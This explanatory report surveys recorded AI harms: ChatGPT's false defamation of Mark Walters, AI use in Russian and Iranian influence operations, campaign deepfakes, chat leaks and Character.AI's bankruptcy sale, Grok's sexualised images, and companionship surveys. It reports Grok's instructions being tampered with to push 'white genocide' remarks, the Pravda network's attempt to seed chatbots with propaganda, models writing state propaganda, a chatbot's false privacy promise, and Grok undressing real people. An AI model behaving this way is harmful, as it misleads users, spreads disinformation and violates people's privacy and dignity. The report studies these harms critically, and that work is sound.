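A chatbot can also invent accusations against a real person. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the answer or publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for the company. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

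A false statement in a search summary can reach many more readers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result, a kind of damage that Walters could not show.

People can also complain under European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate even if nobody believes the errors. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator about a ChatGPT answer that falsely said a Norwegian man had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. The answer also included true details, including his home town. The group argued that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse a company from the duty to be accurate.

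Complaints and lawsuits are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people rarely see what a chatbot tells others about them. Someone could lose a job or a tenancy over an invented accusation without learning of it.

### Whether warnings are enough

By 2026 a lawyer could hardly claim that nobody had warned him about AI errors. AI companies tell users to check important answers, and courts expect lawyers to do so whatever tool they use. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how much AI could "hallucinate", and one of the justices asked him whether he ever watched the news.

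But a warning is harder to heed when the text gives no sign of being wrong. An invented court decision has plausible parties, a court and a date, and models state it as confidently as a real one because their training rewards guessing. The EBU and BBC list an over-confident tone among the faults of news assistants. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it provides. Checking also takes time, and people often use these tools to save time.

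Professionals have a duty to check the briefs and medical notes they sign, so the warning is a strong argument against Aarons. It is a weaker argument against people who represent themselves in court, because they often cannot afford a lawyer and may not know where to look up a case. It is no argument against Aarons's client, or a patient whose notes contain an invented finding, because neither of them used the chatbot or saw its warning.

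## Recorded propaganda in influence operations and election campaigns

At the height of its operation during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people publishing almost 1,000 posts, comments and images a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model can now do much of that work. It can write fluent English for an operator who speaks little of it, write in a different style for each fake account, and rewrite a news story with a new slant in seconds.

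Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution (KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*). Even well-written posts reach few people if the fake account has few followers.

### Two operations that found an audience

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two operations that did reach an audience (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The Russian one, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a supposed research institute in Latin America. Its leader, Mia Clark, was invented, but its local researchers were real people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

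*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Dark Clark spread fake audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, it released another fake recording, of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

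AI played a fairly small part in this. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, and fake material made up a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The institute's staff seem to have written most of its research themselves. The progress reports also helped expose the operation. They discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians controlled the institute.

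The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and, under their names, offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One fake author posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles under four of the invented names.

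Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. The same operators also used the writing tool to generate batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Unlike the articles, the comments did not have an outlet's existing readership.

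### How OpenAI rates reach

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. At level 1, a campaign stays within one community or platform. At level 6, it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

| Operation | Date of report | Evidence of reach | Rating |
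|---|---|---|---|
| First five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | Little | 2 or lower |
| Chinese campaign against American data centres | June 2026 | No meaningful audience | 1 |
| Russian promotion of a fake institute | August 2026 | Few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists | October 2026 | Nearly 100 published articles | 4 |
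| Dark Clark | October 2026 | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | 5 |

The Chinese campaign used invented American and immigrant personas, and its operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically (OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026)). The campaign did not gain an audience despite the automation, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* described the result as "basically nothing".

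OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the fake institute, which called itself the International Burke Institute and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, but not to write the site's articles. The institute disputes press coverage of these findings, but UNICEF denies the website's claim that it is a partner (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*).

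The Breakout Scale measures how far a story travelled, not how many people saw or believed it. Dark Clark scored 5 largely because of a single chain of events. Its operators told their superiors that they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. His response shows that the story reached a politician, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

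The operators also had a reason to exaggerate, because they were reporting to the people who paid them. OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they did not cause.

### What companies cannot see

Takedown reports contain evidence that outsiders rarely get, such as an operator's instructions and internal memos. But each company sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

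Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake personas for clients. The operation used Claude to write the personas' comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already banned the operator behind an operation that Anthropic exposed, so a ban may only send an operator to a competitor.

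Some competitors' models help far more often. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It left out claims that a fact-check had rated true, and its requests did not mention propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated or strengthened the claim in 9% of its replies, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, did so in about 91%. The two other small Mistral models also often added false details of their own. Anyone can run models like these on their own computer, where no company can see the requests.

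Companies also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot count the ones they leave out. Companies benefit from appearing vigilant, and perhaps from showing that their products made little difference. The rise in OpenAI's highest rating from 2 to 5 might therefore reflect more successful operations, better detection or a different choice of cases.

### A Russian site before and after AI

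In *Generative propaganda*, independent researchers (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation. The site copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it began publishing rewritten versions. One of the first carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained traces of the operators' instructions, such as a request for a cynical tone about NATO.

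The researchers downloaded all 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before the change. The researchers left the two months just before the change out of the baseline because the site had cut back its output then, which would have made the increase look larger.

The case for a causal effect rests on timing. The study had no comparison site that did not adopt AI, and the researchers acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time. A new budget or more staff could also have raised output. Copying and pasting already took little effort, so AI's clearer contribution was to produce text that had whatever slant the operators wanted and that a search engine would not trace to its source.

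AI let the site use new sources. It had relied mainly on The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster, whose articles already suited its purpose. Now it could take a Fox News story and add the hostility to Ukraine, or translate a Russian article. The researchers conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They estimated the mix of 28 topics in each article and calculated its entropy, which is zero for a single topic and higher for a mix of several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures variety within articles, so a site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero.

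In a survey experiment, articles from after the change were about as persuasive as earlier ones. But the site's most successful stories did not depend on how much it published. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. The rewritten news probably served mostly to make the site look real.

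### Instructions left in the text

CopyCop, a network of fake news sites in the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516, left even more of its AI instructions in its published articles. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,646 French articles collected from 84 of its sites. On 50 of the sites, at least one article contained apparent traces of the instructions or of the model's response to them. One article ended with a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its own compliance. The points included condemning President Macron, condemning Ukraine's leaders, speaking well of Putin and not mentioning other media.

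The researchers used another language model to find these traces, and it flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total. Some of the evidence is weak because they counted stray English as a trace, including an invitation to subscribe by email that common blogging software inserts automatically. The checklist and the 115 articles in which a model commented on its task are much harder to explain without AI.

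Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the French newspaper group Ouest-France. Repetition alone doesn't prove that AI wrote them, since people can copy and paste, as DC Weekly's operators did. To identify the model, the researchers had seven models rewrite the articles, on the theory that models change machine-written text less than human writing. The results pointed to Meta's Llama 3 family and perhaps to Mistral's models. Both companies release models that operators can run privately, so this operation might never have appeared in a takedown report.

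Attempts to detect AI from style alone are less convincing. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared 1,063 posts by known Russian accounts during a 2016 presidential debate with 132,923 posts from a debate in 2024. Retweets fell from 40% to almost none, and posts on the same subject went from nearly identical wording to varied wording. But the 2024 posts were general election posts, not the output of a known operation, so the study compared Russian trolls with everyone in the later dataset. The two changes are also largely the same change, because the identical posts in 2016 were mostly retweets. Cho and Yoon say that their study does not establish that AI caused the difference. It also does not establish that influence operations changed their style.

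### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

An operator could also reach people through the sources that chatbots use. According to Quelle and colleagues, the Moscow-based Pravda network, with about 150 web domains, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers suspect that it published them so that AI systems would train on them or find them in web searches.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story in three ways: neutrally, assuming the story was true, and as someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of the 450 answers.

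Researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year disputed how widespread the problem was. In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated pro-Kremlin disinformation and 8% cited the Pravda network. The citations appeared mainly when a question concerned an obscure claim that reliable outlets had not covered. This favours the less alarming explanation that chatbots cite the network because they find nothing else. This test and the earlier one used different questions and chatbots, and neither measures how often ordinary users get such answers, since they seldom ask about these stories. In the 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked the false stories put to them.

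Ordinary state media may matter more than planted articles. Quelle and colleagues cite a *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues (2026), in which models rated governments more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language also controls much of what a model learns from it, whether or not it intends to influence chatbots.

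### Grok's remarks about South Africa

A company that runs a chatbot can influence its answers directly, through its instructions. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change broke its policies, and promised to publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock. The company did not name the person responsible.

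Whoever made the change immediately gained access to a large audience, which most of the operations OpenAI has banned lacked. But the remarks were so out of place that users noticed within hours. A milder instruction to slant only the answers to questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders catch such changes, but it would not reveal a slant that came from training.

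### AI in American campaigns

Most political use of AI is not covert. A candidate who has a chatbot draft a policy page is doing much the same as one who hires a speechwriter. Counts of AI content usually combine such uses with ones that deceive voters, such as a campaign fabricating statements by an opponent.

Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI-generated content in the websites, emails and X posts of candidates in US elections from 2023 to 2025. Detection software flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. They found one statement disclosing AI use across all the websites and none in a sample of 505 posts with flagged images.

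The figure for images may consist mostly of false positives. In a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated, the image detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the images that were not AI-generated (5.2% of the total). At that rate, it would have flagged more campaign images than it did even if no campaign had used AI. Its false-positive rate on ordinary campaign photographs must therefore be lower, but the study does not show how much lower. The detector also missed about a third of the AI images in the test. The text detector has been more accurate, although some of the text it flagged was only partly AI-written.

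The lack of disclosure may be legal. About half the states have laws on AI in elections, but nearly all cover only "materially deceptive" content, which does not include a chatbot-written policy page. Candidates in states with these laws used about as much AI as candidates elsewhere. The researchers did not measure deception, so the laws may still have reduced it.

The study ended before the midterm elections of November 2026, when spending on AI advertising rose sharply. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI ads (cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) gives a higher total, more than 3,000 times that of 2024, and reports that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That would put 2024 spending below about $62,000,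 so low that some of the growth may come from better counting.

These totals are what sponsors paid to run the ads, so an ad with one AI-generated shot of an empty factory counts at its full cost, just as a deepfake does. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reports uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Of the 220 videos made at least partly with AI that the Wesleyan project had found by 11 October, more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. The lack of disclosure matters little for a shot of an empty factory, but a voter could easily mistake the fabricated monologue for a real speech.

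### Whether any of it changed votes

There is hardly any evidence that AI propaganda has changed votes. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues, but nobody can tell how the people who saw it would otherwise have voted. The effects of older operations are also hard to establish. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, and researchers still disagree about what effect they had.

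The persuasion experiments cannot fill this gap because their participants were paid to have conversations, while someone who encounters an influence operation may only glance at a post or read one article. A campaign could measure the effect of its own AI ads by showing them in randomly chosen districts and comparing the vote there with the vote in the other districts. To study covert operations, researchers would first need to know who saw the material, and probably only the platforms that carried it have those records.

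## Recorded privacy losses from chatbots and image generators

Most recorded privacy losses happened when users published their own chats by mistake, companies left servers open, or lawyers and bidders sought access to stored conversations. These routes are simpler than those used in the laboratory, where researchers have to extract private facts from a model or infer them from clues. People have also used image generators to make sexual pictures of real people who never posed for them.

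### Chats that users published by mistake

A ChatGPT user who wanted to show a conversation to a friend could click "Share", which put a copy on a public web page with an address too long to guess. In 2025 the menu also offered a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller print explaining that the chat could appear in web searches. If the user ticked the box, Google could index the page, and anyone could find it by searching for ChatGPT's sharing address together with a word such as "divorce".

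At the end of July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared conversations this way. The pages did not show users' names, but some people had typed identifying details into their chats. OpenAI quickly removed the option, which it said made accidental sharing too easy, and asked search engines to drop the pages. By then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations, according to the news site 404 Media, and removing pages from Google does not delete such copies. In August *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button gave no warning.

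The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. To publish a chat there, a user had to press one button to share it and another to post it. Journalists soon found medical questions, home addresses and accounts of legal trouble in the feed, sometimes under the person's Instagram name. Although these users had pressed both buttons, many of the posts make sense only if the writer thought nobody else would read them. In June, Meta added a clearer warning.

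### Servers that companies left open

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open server belonging to the Hong Kong developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The server relayed messages, pictures and videos between users and their AI companions. It had no password, so anyone who found its address could see this content without users doing anything to share it. Cybernews counted more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly 100 messages per person. The developer closed the server after Cybernews reported it.

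The server held no names or email addresses, but it held internet addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with data from other leaks. The messages may also have contained clues to who wrote them.

Larger leaks have followed. In early 2026 a security researcher told 404 Media that he had been able to access about 300 million messages from 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. The developer had set up the app's database incorrectly.

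In both cases an outsider read the data and could describe it, so the exposure is easy to prove, but any resulting harm is much harder to trace. Nobody has shown whether criminals copied the messages before the developers secured them. Someone who was later blackmailed might not know which of several leaks the material came from, and would have good reason not to go public. The lack of documented victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody was hurt. Lists of known leaks also omit any that only criminals discovered.

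### What companies keep by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats in the training data. Some kept chats indefinitely, so a leak could expose even old conversations. The study relied on published documents, which the researchers often found incomplete, so it shows what companies allow themselves to do rather than what they do with any particular chat.

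In 2025, later than the other companies, Anthropic asked existing users of its consumer products to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch already set to "on". Users can turn it off, but those who click through without reading leave it on. For users who left it on, Anthropic extended the storage period from 30 days to five years.

A court can also override a user's choice to delete. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but on 13 May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep them. The order affected most users, though not business and university customers with certain contracts. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI still had to hold much of what it had already saved.

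In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. A more senior judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026, partly because those details would be removed and the court had limited who could see the chats. The limits on access are probably the stronger protection, since removing names often leaves enough clues to identify a writer. There is no public evidence that the lawyers misused the chats. Even so, people who had deleted a conversation lost the control over it that deleting it had seemed to give them.

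### The chats in Character.AI's bankruptcy

The companion app Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information.

The company argues that the policy already allows a transfer to a buyer. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". The office also quoted what a chatbot on the platform said about privacy: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." The chatbot had no control over what the company did with its records, so this was a confabulation, which could lead people to reveal more.

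In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a newly formed company, signed a contract to buy Character.AI for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without asking for their consent again. Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about privacy after the sale.

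According to a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*), the planned sale of Character AI users' private chats would have covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also included location data and the company's internal risk scores (Bradbury, 2026, *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale*). The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed it (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

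Some terms had changed by 2 December, when the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The buyer would receive adults' chats, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a real concession to the states, although it may not cover teenagers who registered as adults unless the company has worked out their true age.

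Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It argues that the chats must move so that people can keep using their accounts and characters. That is a reasonable argument for active users, who could lose years of conversations if the platform closed, but it is weaker for people who have left. According to the Trustee's filing, the platform had 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, 9 million of the 21 million US accounts would be inactive in a typical month.

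As of 5 December 2026, the court had not decided whether the buyer could have the adults' chats. A hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. Judge Brendan Shannon's decisions so far concern how the sale should proceed:

- On 30 October he declined to require a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on users' data, but encouraged the company to consider one (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026)).
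- On 4 November he approved the rules for the auction, as the company reported in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).
- The court later did order an ombudsman's review, and the Trustee chose the privacy expert Lucy Thomson, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*.
- In late November he accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI name its backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

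Excluding children's accounts from the sale may not remove all their data, because Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations and a model can memorise parts of its training data. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should first establish how the company built its models. The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. They cite earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy such models. One concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss programme that had collected information from children under 13. No public evidence shows that Character.AI's models can reproduce a particular child's chats, but neither the buyer nor the court can rule this out from the sale terms alone.

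### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. When a woman posted an ordinary picture of herself, a stranger would reply, tag Grok and ask for an image of her in a bikini or a sexual pose. The stranger didn't need to steal a private picture or know how to edit one. Grok would alter the photograph and post the result publicly, often where she and her followers could see it.

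The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit group, estimated the scale from a random sample, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports. Grok produced about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December and 9 January. CCDH took 20,000 of them and used AI to help classify them. It counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each image in the sample stood for about 231 in the full set, so

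12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

The estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is based on about 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The people in the images were likely children, and the group's definition of sexualised images included swimwear and underwear as well as explicit scenes.

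Chance matters much less for the total of 3 million, because nearly 13,000 images support it. Classification errors and the question of consent matter more. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests. Some images may have shown invented adults, or users who asked for pictures of themselves. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

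*The New York Times* separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with 273,000 in CCDH's estimate, which also included men and children. The two estimates are close enough to show that Grok posted these images on a very large scale, but neither gives the number of people harmed, since one person might appear in hundreds of images.

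At least some victims were clearly real people. According to heise's *Analyses*, CCDH's examples included recognisable singers, actresses and politicians, and a student's selfie that Grok had "undressed", which people could still view days later.

### Why a false image can invade privacy

These images violate privacy even though they reveal nothing true about anyone's body. Privacy is partly about keeping facts secret, but it is also about controlling who may look at one's body, and in what setting. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has agreed to let people see it, but not to let a stranger put her in a sexual scene in front of her colleagues. The image humiliates her because people recognise her in it, whether or not they think it is real.

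This makes it different from the false embezzlement accusation against Mark Walters. An accusation does most of its damage if people believe it, so a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes can help. A label reading "made by AI" would correct a false belief about the photograph, but the humiliation would remain. European data protection law also covers false information about a person, which was the basis of the Norwegian complaint about ChatGPT. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* emphasises that users made the images from ordinary photographs posted online, so almost anyone with a public picture could become a target.

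The harm is also easier to trace than harm from a leaked database. The image and the request are often still on the page, and the victim does not have to show that someone later used the image against her, because publishing it already injured her.

### The official response to Grok

X at first held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. It limited the image feature to paying customers on 8–9 January and restricted it further on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to generate undressed images of people. About 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible in mid-January. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that found these deepfakes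 on Grok's platform months after xAI had promised to act.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

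The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. A separate EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. The Grok case supports her doubt about new rules, since X was already subject to the Act when it let millions of people use the feature. But a ban has one advantage, which is that a regulator can check much more quickly whether a product undresses people in images than whether a company assessed its risks properly.

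### Faces and posts collected without consent

People can also lose control of their data without using an AI product. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Its neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photographs of the same person. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software returns the photographs whose lists are closest, along with links to their sources. Those links may lead to the person's name, friends and workplace.

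The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, ruling that the regulator lacked jurisdiction because Clearview sold its service only to foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal, so the fine remained unsettled.

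Language models raise a similar problem with people's posts. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with people about this, and had no proper age checks. The authority also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of a March 2023 bug that showed some users the titles of other people's chats. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The decision still records how the regulator understood OpenAI's conduct, but no one can now cite the fine as precedent for treating such training as unlawful.

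The same authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in April 2025. It had already blocked the companion app in 2023 over risks to children. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data and had no working age check, although the company claimed to exclude minors. No court is known to have overturned this fine. The authority also opened a second inquiry, into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika and handled users' data during training.

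## Surveys and usage logs on companionship and crisis

Estimates of how many people use AI for company range from about 4% to 72%, depending on who answers and how researchers word the question. Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 UK adults in their four-week trial about their AI use before the trial. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys that asked about particular uses. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites another survey, in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI as a companion.

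| People asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the past year | 33% |
| UK adults | The same, every week | 8% |
| UK adults | The same, every day | 4% |
| US adults | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 10% |
| US adults | Companionship from chatbots | 4% |
| US teenagers | Any use of AI as a companion | 72% |
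| US teenagers | Casual conversation with chatbots | 16% |
| US teenagers | Emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% |

*Living with AI Companions* cites what appears to be the same survey, in which more than half of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month, so teenagers who tried a companion once do not explain the 72%. The gap more likely comes from what counted as a companion. The UK figures may be somewhat high, because everyone in that sample had agreed to talk to an AI for a month.

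Few of these people use products sold as companions. In Kirk's sample, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. These are probably percentages of the people who had used AI for company, since only 33% of the sample had. If so, fewer than 2% of the whole sample used a companion product (0.05 × 0.33). In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social reasons. About 75% named a general-purpose model as their companion, and 20% named a companion app.

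Estimates of companionship use can vary just as much within one group of users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. This last figure is the least reliable, because some of the conversations were role-play and the paper also gives a figure of 47.8% for people whose main use was something else, which is hard to reconcile with 92.9% overall.

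### Who reports lower well-being

Zhang's study (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) also measured well-being, using six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who named companionship as their main use scored 0.48 standard deviations lower than other users. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. Across the whole sample, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

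People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use, but the link was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. People with small networks also had lower well-being, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use made this worse.

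Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), makes a stronger causal claim than the study's design supports. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they cannot rule out that unhappy people were more likely to look for a companion in the first place.

In Sahandi and Banks's analysis, people with closer bonds to their AI companion felt much more cared for by it, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness.

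### Whether loneliness or companionship comes first

In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times to see whether loneliness rises before or after chatbot use. They can also compare each person with their own usual level, which rules out lasting differences such as shyness, but not causes that change over time. A divorce, for example, might make someone turn to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier by July.

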